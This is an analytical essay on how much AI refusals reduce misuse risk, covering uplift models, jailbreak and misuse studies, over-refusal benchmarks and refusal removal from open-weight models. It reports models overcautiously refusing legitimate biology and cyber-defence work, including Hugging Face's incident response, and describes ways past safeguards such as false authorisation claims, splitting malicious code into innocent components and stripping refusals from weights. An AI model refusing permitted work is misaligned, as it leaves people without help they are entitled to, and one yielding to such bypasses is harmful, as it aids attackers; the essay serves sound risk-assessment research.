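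*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes its calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argues that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. By contrast, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published the same month, concluded that nobody could yet base an estimate of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on solid real-world statistics. Anthropic instead identified the most likely ways for AI to help someone get such a weapon and argued that its safeguards put significant obstacles in the way.

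But Anthropic's argument also relied on a guessed number. Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Somebody working for two months could then expect such a jailbreak on 6 to 12 days, which might be enough for dozens of questions, so the estimate doesn't mean that the safeguards would stop 80% to 90% of attackers. The explicit model seems better here because the developer has to specify how long attackers persist, although its result shouldn't be read as a forecast.

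The uplift model also makes six simplifying assumptions, some of them false. One is that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when attackers can share a jailbreak. Another is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, so the model leaves out any increase in attacks because AI makes them easier. The safety case also assumes that the AI can raise the risk only by helping novices along one route, so it doesn't cover skilled attackers.

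### Novices and skilled attackers

Including skilled attackers in a risk assessment can change how much refusals are worth. Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 skilled people each attempt one attack. Without a model, a novice has a 0.1% chance of success and a skilled person has a 5% chance. A model that never refuses raises those chances to 0.5% and 10%.

Anyone who can't get past the refusals has the same chance as without the model. If 5% of novices get past them, 50 novices have a 0.5% chance and the other 950 have a 0.1% chance, so the expected number of novice successes is 0.25 + 0.95, or 1.2. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

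| Situation | Expected novice successes | Expected skilled successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Model that never refuses | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 5% of novices and 90% of skilled people get past refusals | 1.2 | 0.95 | 2.15 |
| 60% of novices and all skilled people get past refusals | 3.4 | 1 | 4.4 |

A model that never refuses adds 4.5 expected successes. In the third row, refusals reduce that by about 86%, to 0.65, even though nine in ten skilled people get past them. The reduction is this large because novices account for 4 of the 4.5 extra successes. In the last row, refusals remove only about 36%. The same model could move from the third row to something like the last one in a day if somebody posted a working jailbreak online.

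In these figures, every success counts as equally harmful. If a novice's success does one unit of harm and a skilled person's does 100, the expected harm is 51 units without a model, 105 with a model that never refuses, and 96.2 with the refusals in the third row. Refusals then remove 8.8 of the 54 extra units, or about 16%. They would remove half if a skilled person's success did nine times as much harm as a novice's.

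The example gives refusals slightly less credit than the safety case would. In the safety case, a novice who spends weeks on failed jailbreaks has less time for everything else, and may end up less likely to succeed than they would have been without the model. Some attackers probably would waste time this way, but a sensible one would give up on jailbreaking.

Experiments can estimate two of the inputs in this example: how much a model helps a novice, and how much of that help remains after a jailbreak.

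### How much models help novices in the laboratory

The example assumes that an unrestricted model makes a novice five times as likely to succeed. The best evidence on this is the 153-person trial that CSIS cites, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither group received a protocol.

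The participants used harmless materials to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also found signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, they pooled the results and estimated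 that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, for example a fivefold increase, and then test whether the result rules it out. The trial's range excludes a fivefold increase on these tasks with these models, so it is informative by that standard.

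If the invented example used the trial's estimate, that the model makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a model that never refuses would add 0.9 expected successes instead of 4.5. The refusals in the third row would then remove about 48% of the uplift instead of 86%, because less of it would come from novices. At 2.6 times, the top of the range, they would remove about 75%. The trial tested laboratory tasks, not attacks, so these percentages only illustrate how much the result depends on the help novices get. When the model helps novices less, refusals are less valuable, but there is also less risk for them to remove.

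The trial can't show whether refusals stop anyone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues don't mention removing the trained refusals, so these were probably still in place, but participants doing harmless work were less likely to trigger them than someone making a weapon. The result is therefore closer to an estimate of how much models could help novices with most safeguards off.

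Even as an estimate of that, it may be too high or too low. The participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, obstacles a model may not help much with. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, errors that newer models may make less often. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

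### What novices got from a jailbroken model

In 2025, Anthropic tested how much a jailbroken model helps novices. The 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience, and they had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight used only the internet, eight used a helpful-only model, and eight used a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them.

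The helpful-only group wrote significantly better plans than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, even though its members were given three days to work because of technical problems, while the other groups had two. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak greatly reduced the model's usefulness.

Groups of eight are too small to show that the jailbreak gave no help. The result also covers only one jailbreak, and written plans rather than laboratory work. Anthropic warns against assuming that it applies to every jailbreak. It doesn't apply to the automated jailbreak that OpenAI found for GPT-5.6, which barely reduced that model's performance in cybersecurity.

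The trial still shows that an assessor can't assume everyone who gets an answer has the help of an unrestricted model. In the last row of the example, 60% of novices get past the refusals. If they lose half of the model's help by using a jailbreak, their chance of success is 0.3% instead of 0.5%, and refusals remove about 62% of the uplift instead of 36%. That loss matters much less in the third row, where few novices get past the refusals.

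Fewer people also get substantial help when it requires many answers. In Anthropic's public challenge to get past an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people succeeded on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, but only four succeeded on all eight. An assessor who counted only the first question would have greatly underestimated how well the classifiers stopped people who needed every answer.

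### What offenders did when a model refused

Developers' reports on misuse can show how some real offenders respond to a refusal, which experiments with volunteers can't. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers novel offensive abilities. According to IT Brew (2025), the company also reported that its models "refused requests that were clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application."

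People who were refused often changed their request and kept working. OpenAI describes an operator, apparently connected to Russian-speaking criminal groups, who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop tools for stealing passwords. When the model refused direct requests for malicious code, the operator asked for innocent-looking components, such as code that loads a program straight into a computer's memory. The refusals probably slowed the operator down, since someone had to know which components to ask for and how to combine them. That would be harder for a novice than for this operator.

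Refusals have also blocked one part of an operation without making the user leave. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that offenders may use different AI models at different stages, so one model's refusal may not stop the campaign.

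Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to generate ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and then sold it. This is roughly what the example calls a novice getting past refusals, so the share of novices who do so in cybercrime is above zero, but one case isn't enough to estimate it.

#### Cheaper attacks

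The cases OpenAI and Anthropic describe mostly involve attackers doing familiar things faster. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up the findings on attacks as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

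Making attacks easier to attempt can still do a lot of harm. If an AI model doubled the number of attempts in the example without making each one likelier to succeed, expected successes would rise from 1.5 to 3. The uplift model would not include any of this increase.

Whether attackers make more attempts depends on what was holding them back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that risk depends not only on a model's abilities but also on whether attackers adopt it and how much damage they do with it. They note that models can write convincing phishing emails cheaply, but the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Perhaps writing the email was never the hard part, in which case refusing to write it would have prevented little harm. Figures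 from 2023 are weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which can carry out much more of an attack.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's 2026 cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Fable or Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The stronger safeguards on Fable may have worked, but there was also less opportunity for misuse, because the public could use Fable for only about two months of the period and Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted partners. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

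#### The offenders nobody caught

Misuse reports describe only the people the developer found. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had identified them. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The share among all malicious users could be quite different.

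Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, of whom 300 are careless and have a 60% chance of being caught, while 700 disguise their requests and have a 5% chance. The developer would ban about 180 careless people and 35 careful ones, so careless people would make up 84% of the banned accounts but only 30% of the people misusing the model. If careless people are also refused more often, the banned accounts will make refusals look more effective against misuse than they are.

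The reports can also make refusals look less effective than they are, because someone who asks once for help with a crime, gets a refusal and gives up may never do enough to appear in a case study. Such people could be the main reason that refusals reduce harm.

Developers could report, from records they may already hold, what share of accounts stop after one refusal on a dangerous subject, what share reword the request, and how many attempts the rest make. These figures would replace one of the uplift model's guesses, how long people keep trying, with a measurement, though they would include curious people with no harmful plans and miss those who moved to another account or model. Developers could also estimate how many offenders their detectors miss by having investigators review a random sample of accounts that raised no alarm. The sample would have to be large, because if one account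 in 10,000 were malicious, investigators would need to review about 30,000 accounts to expect to find three.

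## How often refusals fall on the wrong requests

Most people who ask a model about viruses or software flaws are doing ordinary work, and some are trying to stop the attacks that developers worry about. A safeguard can therefore fail by blocking a legitimate request as well as by allowing a dangerous one. Jailbreak tests and reports of banned accounts reveal only dangerous requests that were allowed, but several studies from 2026 measured both kinds of error.

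### Hidden hazards in biology

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents refuse the biology tasks they should. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, and many of these contain alarming words. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 are fictional and conceal a hazard, usually in attached data. One is a request for a way to produce a protein described only in an attached file, and the agent has to analyse the file to find out that the protein is a toxin.

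The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They ran six of the models with two sets of supporting software, for a total of 16 configurations, and ran every task three times in each. Of the 5,136 runs, 4,627 gave a usable result. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden hazards, and nearly every configuration refused routine work more often than hazards. The two rates rose together across configurations (r = 0.91), so stricter configurations caught more hazards largely by refusing more of everything.

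In most configurations, the majority of refusals came from the provider's filters rather than the model. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model declined another 4%, or about 7% of the tasks that reached it. Because the filter acts first, nobody can tell what the model would have done with the blocked tasks.

Wintermute and colleagues then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the routine tasks, a third of those that got past the filter. Room to reason seems to have made it more suspicious in general, and it isn't clear that it got better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones. The gain in correct refusals may be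 slightly larger than it looks, because a refusal counted as correct only if the agent's reason matched a human reviewer's. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary because the filters left few runs in which a model made its own decision.

The benchmark is deliberately hard on filters, because its routine tasks are full of suspicious vocabulary and its hazardous ones avoid it. The results therefore don't show that filters block more legitimate than dangerous work among the requests biologists actually send. The routine tasks aren't "perfectly safe", and a cautious developer could reasonably refuse some of them. The companies behind the benchmark have an interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, LatchBio's partner, who describes his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering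 as "one of frustration".

Models can sometimes recognize a harmful request when its purpose is hidden. One task in *ABC-Bench* (2026) concealed its aim of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. The two Claude models also refused more than half the attempts at a second task, on designing DNA fragments, but none at a third, on programming a laboratory robot. That is a better record than in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, though it rests on a single disguised task.

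### When the danger is in the question

Refusals match the danger of a request more closely when its wording makes the danger obvious. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 questions. Experts at SecureBio and elsewhere had judged that models should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions it should have refused, the highest rate of any model, but answered only 76.3% of those it should have answered, the lowest rate. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The questions Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused were mostly borderline, such as general questions about dangerous subjects.

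*RefusalBench* groups 141 prompts into 47 sets of three. Each set applies the same protein-design task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a more worrying organism, and one from the most tightly controlled organisms or toxins. Differences in refusal within a set therefore come from the target, not the type of task. The paper scores each model with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus the rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that refuses all of the most dangerous targets and none of the harmless ones scores 1.

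| Model | Refused, harmless targets | Refused, most dangerous targets | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

Kimi had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models but almost no ability to tell dangerous tasks from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless tasks as version 4.6, which already refused all the dangerous ones. But the third version of each task still describes legitimate research. Someone who designs a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin may be making an antidote, so a refusal there isn't obviously correct. A high J means that a model's refusals match official lists of dangerous organisms, which is not quite the same as matching actual harm. On 15 further prompts that openly sought harm, all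 four models in the table refused every time.

The wrongful refusal rate depends on the prompts as much as other refusal rates do. Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless design tasks in *RefusalBench* but 21% of the harmless questions in *BioTIER*.

These rates can also change within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues reran four models on 2 July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions, up from 45.5%, while GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%, down from 67.2%. Both models' refusal rates on harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had evidently added a filter, since almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from one. Gemini's improvement shows that a developer can sometimes catch more dangerous requests with little effect on other users, at least when the questions are direct.

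### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers, so their purpose was not in doubt. The students used three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude.

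The models refused most often on some of the most urgent work, rejecting 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware. They refused no requests about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that did not.

Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning the competition or saying they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). This could be because students explained themselves when their requests looked worse. To check, Campbell and colleagues had a model remove the statements of authorisation and keep the technical content, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. In one case, Llama refused to help a student write a tool that tries default passwords, then outlined one after the rewording.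 Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, since attackers make them too.

This evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The published rates imply that only about 140 conversations contained a statement of authorisation, so the rewording changed the outcome in about 11 of them. Some of those answers might have changed without the rewording, and the study doesn't report asking the original questions a second time to check. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, seems to come from about ten conversations.

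The count of refusals is probably too high as well. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a sample of 200 responses, this search flagged 50% as refusals, while human judges flagged 35%. Overcounting affects the 12.2% figure more than the comparisons between groups, unless the phrases appear more often in answers about attacks.

The finding does not necessarily contradict the counter-terrorism pilot, where models complied more often with people who claimed to be researchers. The pilot compared those people with others who announced a harmful purpose, whereas Campbell and colleagues compared requests that stated an authorisation with requests that stated none. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) argues that developers should treat authorisation as a signal from the system, not as text in a prompt, which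 is what access tiers now do for vetted customers.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Developers make some of these wrongful refusals on purpose. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories and trains its classifiers to treat each one differently:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
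| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, log analysis, responding to an attack, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

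Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. These fall mostly in the third category and partly in the fourth. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic says the jailbreak that led to the export-control order was of this kind. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. If Anthropic is right, a tester who counts every answer to a blocked request as a serious failure will overstate the danger.

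The margin was even wider in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now rarely notice the filter, but Fable 5 still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, so professional researchers can't use it for much of their work. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish how much more the classifier missed than the old one.

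### What a wider margin costs when attackers are rare

Suppose that a million legitimate users and 100 attackers each send one request. The developer can choose between three margins:

| Margin | Legitimate requests blocked | Attackers answered | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10,000 (1%) | 10 | 0.89 |
| Wide | 100,000 (10%) | 1 | 0.89 |
| Very wide | 500,000 (50%) | 0 | 0.50 |

Moving from the narrow margin to the wide one stops nine more attackers and blocks 90,000 more legitimate requests, or 10,000 for each attacker stopped. Stopping the last attacker blocks another 400,000. If attackers were ten times rarer, the number of legitimate requests blocked per attacker stopped would be ten times higher in both cases.

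Whether the wide margin is worth its cost depends on the harm the attackers would have done. If a wrongful refusal wastes $5 of somebody's time, the wide margin costs $50,000 for each extra attacker it stops. That is a low cost for stopping someone from making a biological weapon but a high one for stopping someone from defacing a website. If half of the nine extra attackers reword their requests and get through anyway, the cost doubles to $100,000 for each one stopped.

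Youden's J is the same for the narrow and wide margins, although the narrow one lets through ten times as many attackers and the wide one blocks ten times as many legitimate requests. The index gives the two error rates equal weight and ignores how rare attackers are, so an assessor couldn't use J alone to choose between them. The very wide margin would rank first on a test made up only of harmful requests.

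*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers judge each type of request by how much an answer contributes to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. By that reasoning, a developer should tolerate more risk on requests that defenders send every day.

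### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, a wide margin for refusals hindered a company that was dealing with an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required sending the models large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

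Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses. It expects some mistakes in that category, but this mistake affected a defender who had little time to appeal. Sending blocked Fable requests to a weaker Opus model is supposed to limit the damage from mistakes, but it doesn't help much if Opus also refuses.

Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in house. It finished the analysis in hours, when such work would usually take days. The company now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It hasn't published how much time it lost to the refusals, and it had the hardware and staff to switch models quickly, which a hospital or a small business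 might not have.

The episode soon became part of the debate about open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

### Counting both errors

Some developers now publish both how often their models answer requests they should refuse and how often they refuse requests they should answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives *BioTIER* results for both kinds of request and cautions that a high refusal rate "does not speak to the cost of refusing legitimate biology requests". The rate of wrongful refusals doesn't measure that harm either, because a student's refused homework question counts the same as a refused request from a security team in the middle of an attack.

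Some of the harm from wrong refusals belongs in the estimate of misuse risk. In the earlier example with 1,000 novices and 10 skilled attackers, refusals cut the expected number of successful attacks from 6 to 2.15. If the same safeguards also delayed defenders and one more attack succeeded as a result, the total would be 3.15, and refusals would have prevented about a quarter fewer attacks than the assessor estimated. The uplift formula in the safety case from UK AISI, Redwood Research and others has no term for attacks that succeed because safeguards delayed defenders.

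No study has measured how many attacks succeed because a model refused to help a defender, so any figure would be a guess. Developers could start by having reviewers sample blocked requests and record what share came from defenders, whether the weaker model finished the job, and how long the user was delayed. They should report vetted customers separately, since an access programme can spare an approved security team most of the disruption but does nothing for a company that first needs help on the day of an attack.

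## What refusal training still does once a model's weights are public

Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because Z.ai had published the model's weights, and anyone planning an attack can download the same weights. Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with them, and further training can remove it. Whether it should still count at all when misuse risk is assessed depends on who is running the model and whether someone has altered it.

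### Who runs the model

| Who runs the model | Safeguards that can apply | Who can remove the trained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, as a service | Trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account rules | Only the developer |
| Another company, as a service | Trained refusals, plus whatever the company adds | That company |
| A private user with an unmodified copy | Trained refusals | The user |
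| A private user with a modified copy | None that depends on the model refusing | Somebody already has |

A model can have the most protection on its developer's own service, because refusal training is part of the weights but systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work are not. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added such systems and had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

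A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can keep its trained refusals, add filters and close the accounts of people who misuse it. But a host can also weaken the refusals. famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that did this to GLM-5.3 and sells access to the modified model for work that includes offensive hacking. Its customers don't need powerful hardware or any skill in altering models.

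Z.ai's licence does little to prevent this. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The rule covers the largest cloud companies, which already have a lot to lose from a scandal, but almost no start-ups.

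Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models in each of these ways, because private copies leave the developer no record.

### What an unmodified copy refuses

In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as a private user might run it, unmodified and with no added filter. It didn't test Z.ai's service or any other company's, and warned that results there might differ.

For the cybersecurity test, CAISI wrote 30 requests about planning attacks, building malicious code, sabotage and evading defences. Each one stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many could otherwise have come from an ordinary security worker. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks it tried on each model.

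CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, the test of exploiting known browser flaws. The model could send up to 300 messages per task, and it never stopped cooperating. Ten tasks is a small sample. Even if they were independent, a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. But the contrast with the 30 openly malicious requests is too large to be chance.

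GLM-5.2's cyber refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the user states a harmful purpose. They stop someone who announces a plan for sabotage but not someone who asks for the same exploit without giving a reason. They still have some value because some offenders are careless, but leaving out the purpose takes no technical skill.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. Refusal training therefore differs between open-weight models, and the differences matter when people use the models without modifying them.

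CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because users who run it themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 both by varying the prompts and by altering the weights. The model refused a direct malicious request. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model complied 64% of the time when testers presented the work as an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time with another simple technique. A copy with weakened refusals complied every time. In that test, a false claim of authorisation got past most of the protection without any change to the weights. Anthropic is a competitor and the result covers one kind of task, so it doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 would answer 64% of all harmful requests.

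### How easy removal has become

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of a poison, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. The Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room.

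The tool's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are his own. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports a separate count of more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by the same general technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

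One person or automated system can download the same model many times, so thirteen million downloads doesn't mean thirteen million users. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b alone had over 3 million downloads a month. At that rate, one popular unaltered model gets about as many downloads in a little over four months as all the altered models made with this tool had received in total. Most people who download open-weight models apparently don't look for a version without refusals.

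Weakening a larger model's refusals takes more work. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours, costing roughly $4,400, to weaken the refusals of a GLM-5.3 model. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese report, gives this as the cost for GLM-5.3, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives it as the cost for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. If Tom's Hardware is right, the full model may have cost more.

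The altered GLM-5.3 refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of requests on three sets of harmful prompts, while the unaltered model refused more than 90% on at least the first two. The altered model scored about the same on a test of scientific ability and only a few percent lower on some cyber tests, though it may have lost more on the other cyber tests. As with gpt-oss, an attacker who wants a model without refusals doesn't have to accept a much weaker one.

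### The case for giving these refusals no credit

Supporters of this view point out that only one person has to remove a model's refusals. If that costs $4,400 and a thousand people use the result, the cost is $4.40 each, and 999 of them don't need to know how to do it. According to Kumari, developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

People who don't know about altered models can learn of them quickly. WXXI News describes a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to get round an AI model's refusals to make scam calls, and another recommended the tool that the Financial Times had tried. It also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. These are anecdotes, and the person in the chat room may have been boasting, but both that person and the forum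 user who asked for help either knew that such models existed or soon found out.

The developers don't claim that refusals last. Google told the Financial Times that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company tests what its open models can do, and withholds any version that poses a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both describe testing before release. An assessor who took the same approach would score the invented model at 70 tasks and give its refusals no credit.

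### The case for giving them some

Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and the download figures are consistent with this. Someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse will usually ask whatever model is at hand. If that model is an unaltered copy, or a service whose host kept the defaults, they may give up after a refusal.

Refusals may also matter when the user is in distress. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told WXXI News that some altered models respond enthusiastically to a bomb plan, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. An unaltered model that refused would at least not encourage that person.

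Some people lack the hardware to run the strongest models. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, says the full model needs at least 217 GB of memory, many times what a good home graphics card holds. Tom's Hardware estimates that running it at a useful speed takes eight specialised chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. Producing 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models write in) on rented chips would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. Tom's Hardware concludes that altered models of this size are harder to use than Anthropic implies.

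That estimate is probably too high for most attackers, because it assumes that one person uses all eight chips, whereas a hosting company shares them among many customers. Anthropic paid far less, $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, when GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's time. Flash is smaller, which explains part of the difference, but customers of the start-up that sells a weakened GLM-5.3 don't have to rent eight chips either.

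#### How much credit

The two cases differ mainly over how many people who get a refusal go on to find an altered copy. The formula for plain requests, *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, can express this if *c* is the share of harmful requests that the unaltered model answers and *q* is the share of refused people who switch to an altered copy. Suppose *c* is 10%. If a quarter of refused people switch, 32.5% of everyone who made a harmful request gets an answer, so the refusals stop about two-thirds of them. If 90% switch, 91% get an answer and the refusals stop fewer than one in ten.

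Nobody has measured *q* for any model, but it should rise after release. There may be no altered copy to switch to on the first day, but a few weeks later there may be dozens, along with services that run them. An assessor who gives a new open-weight model some credit for its refusals should therefore expect that credit to shrink within weeks, even if nobody finds a new jailbreak.

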